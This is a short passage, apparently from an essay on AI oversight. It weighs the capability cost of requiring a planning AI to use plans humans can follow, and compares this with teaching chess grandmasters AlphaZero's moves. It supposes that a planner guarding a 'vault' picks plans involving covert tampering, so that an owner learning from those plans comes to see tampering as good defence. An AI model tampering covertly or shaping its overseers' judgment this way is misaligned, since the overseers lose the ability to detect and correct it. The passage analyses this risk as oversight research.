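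Even so, experts, at least, can evidently learn some unfamiliar methods. If similar teaching raised the best plan that people could follow from 10 to 16, the capability lost by requiring such a plan would fall from 20 to 14.

Teaching would be riskier in the vault than in chess, where a bad idea eventually loses games and everyone can see it. Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays so well. If the vault's owner learned in the same way from the plans the planner chose, and some of those plans involved covert tampering, the owner would learn to see tampering as good defence.
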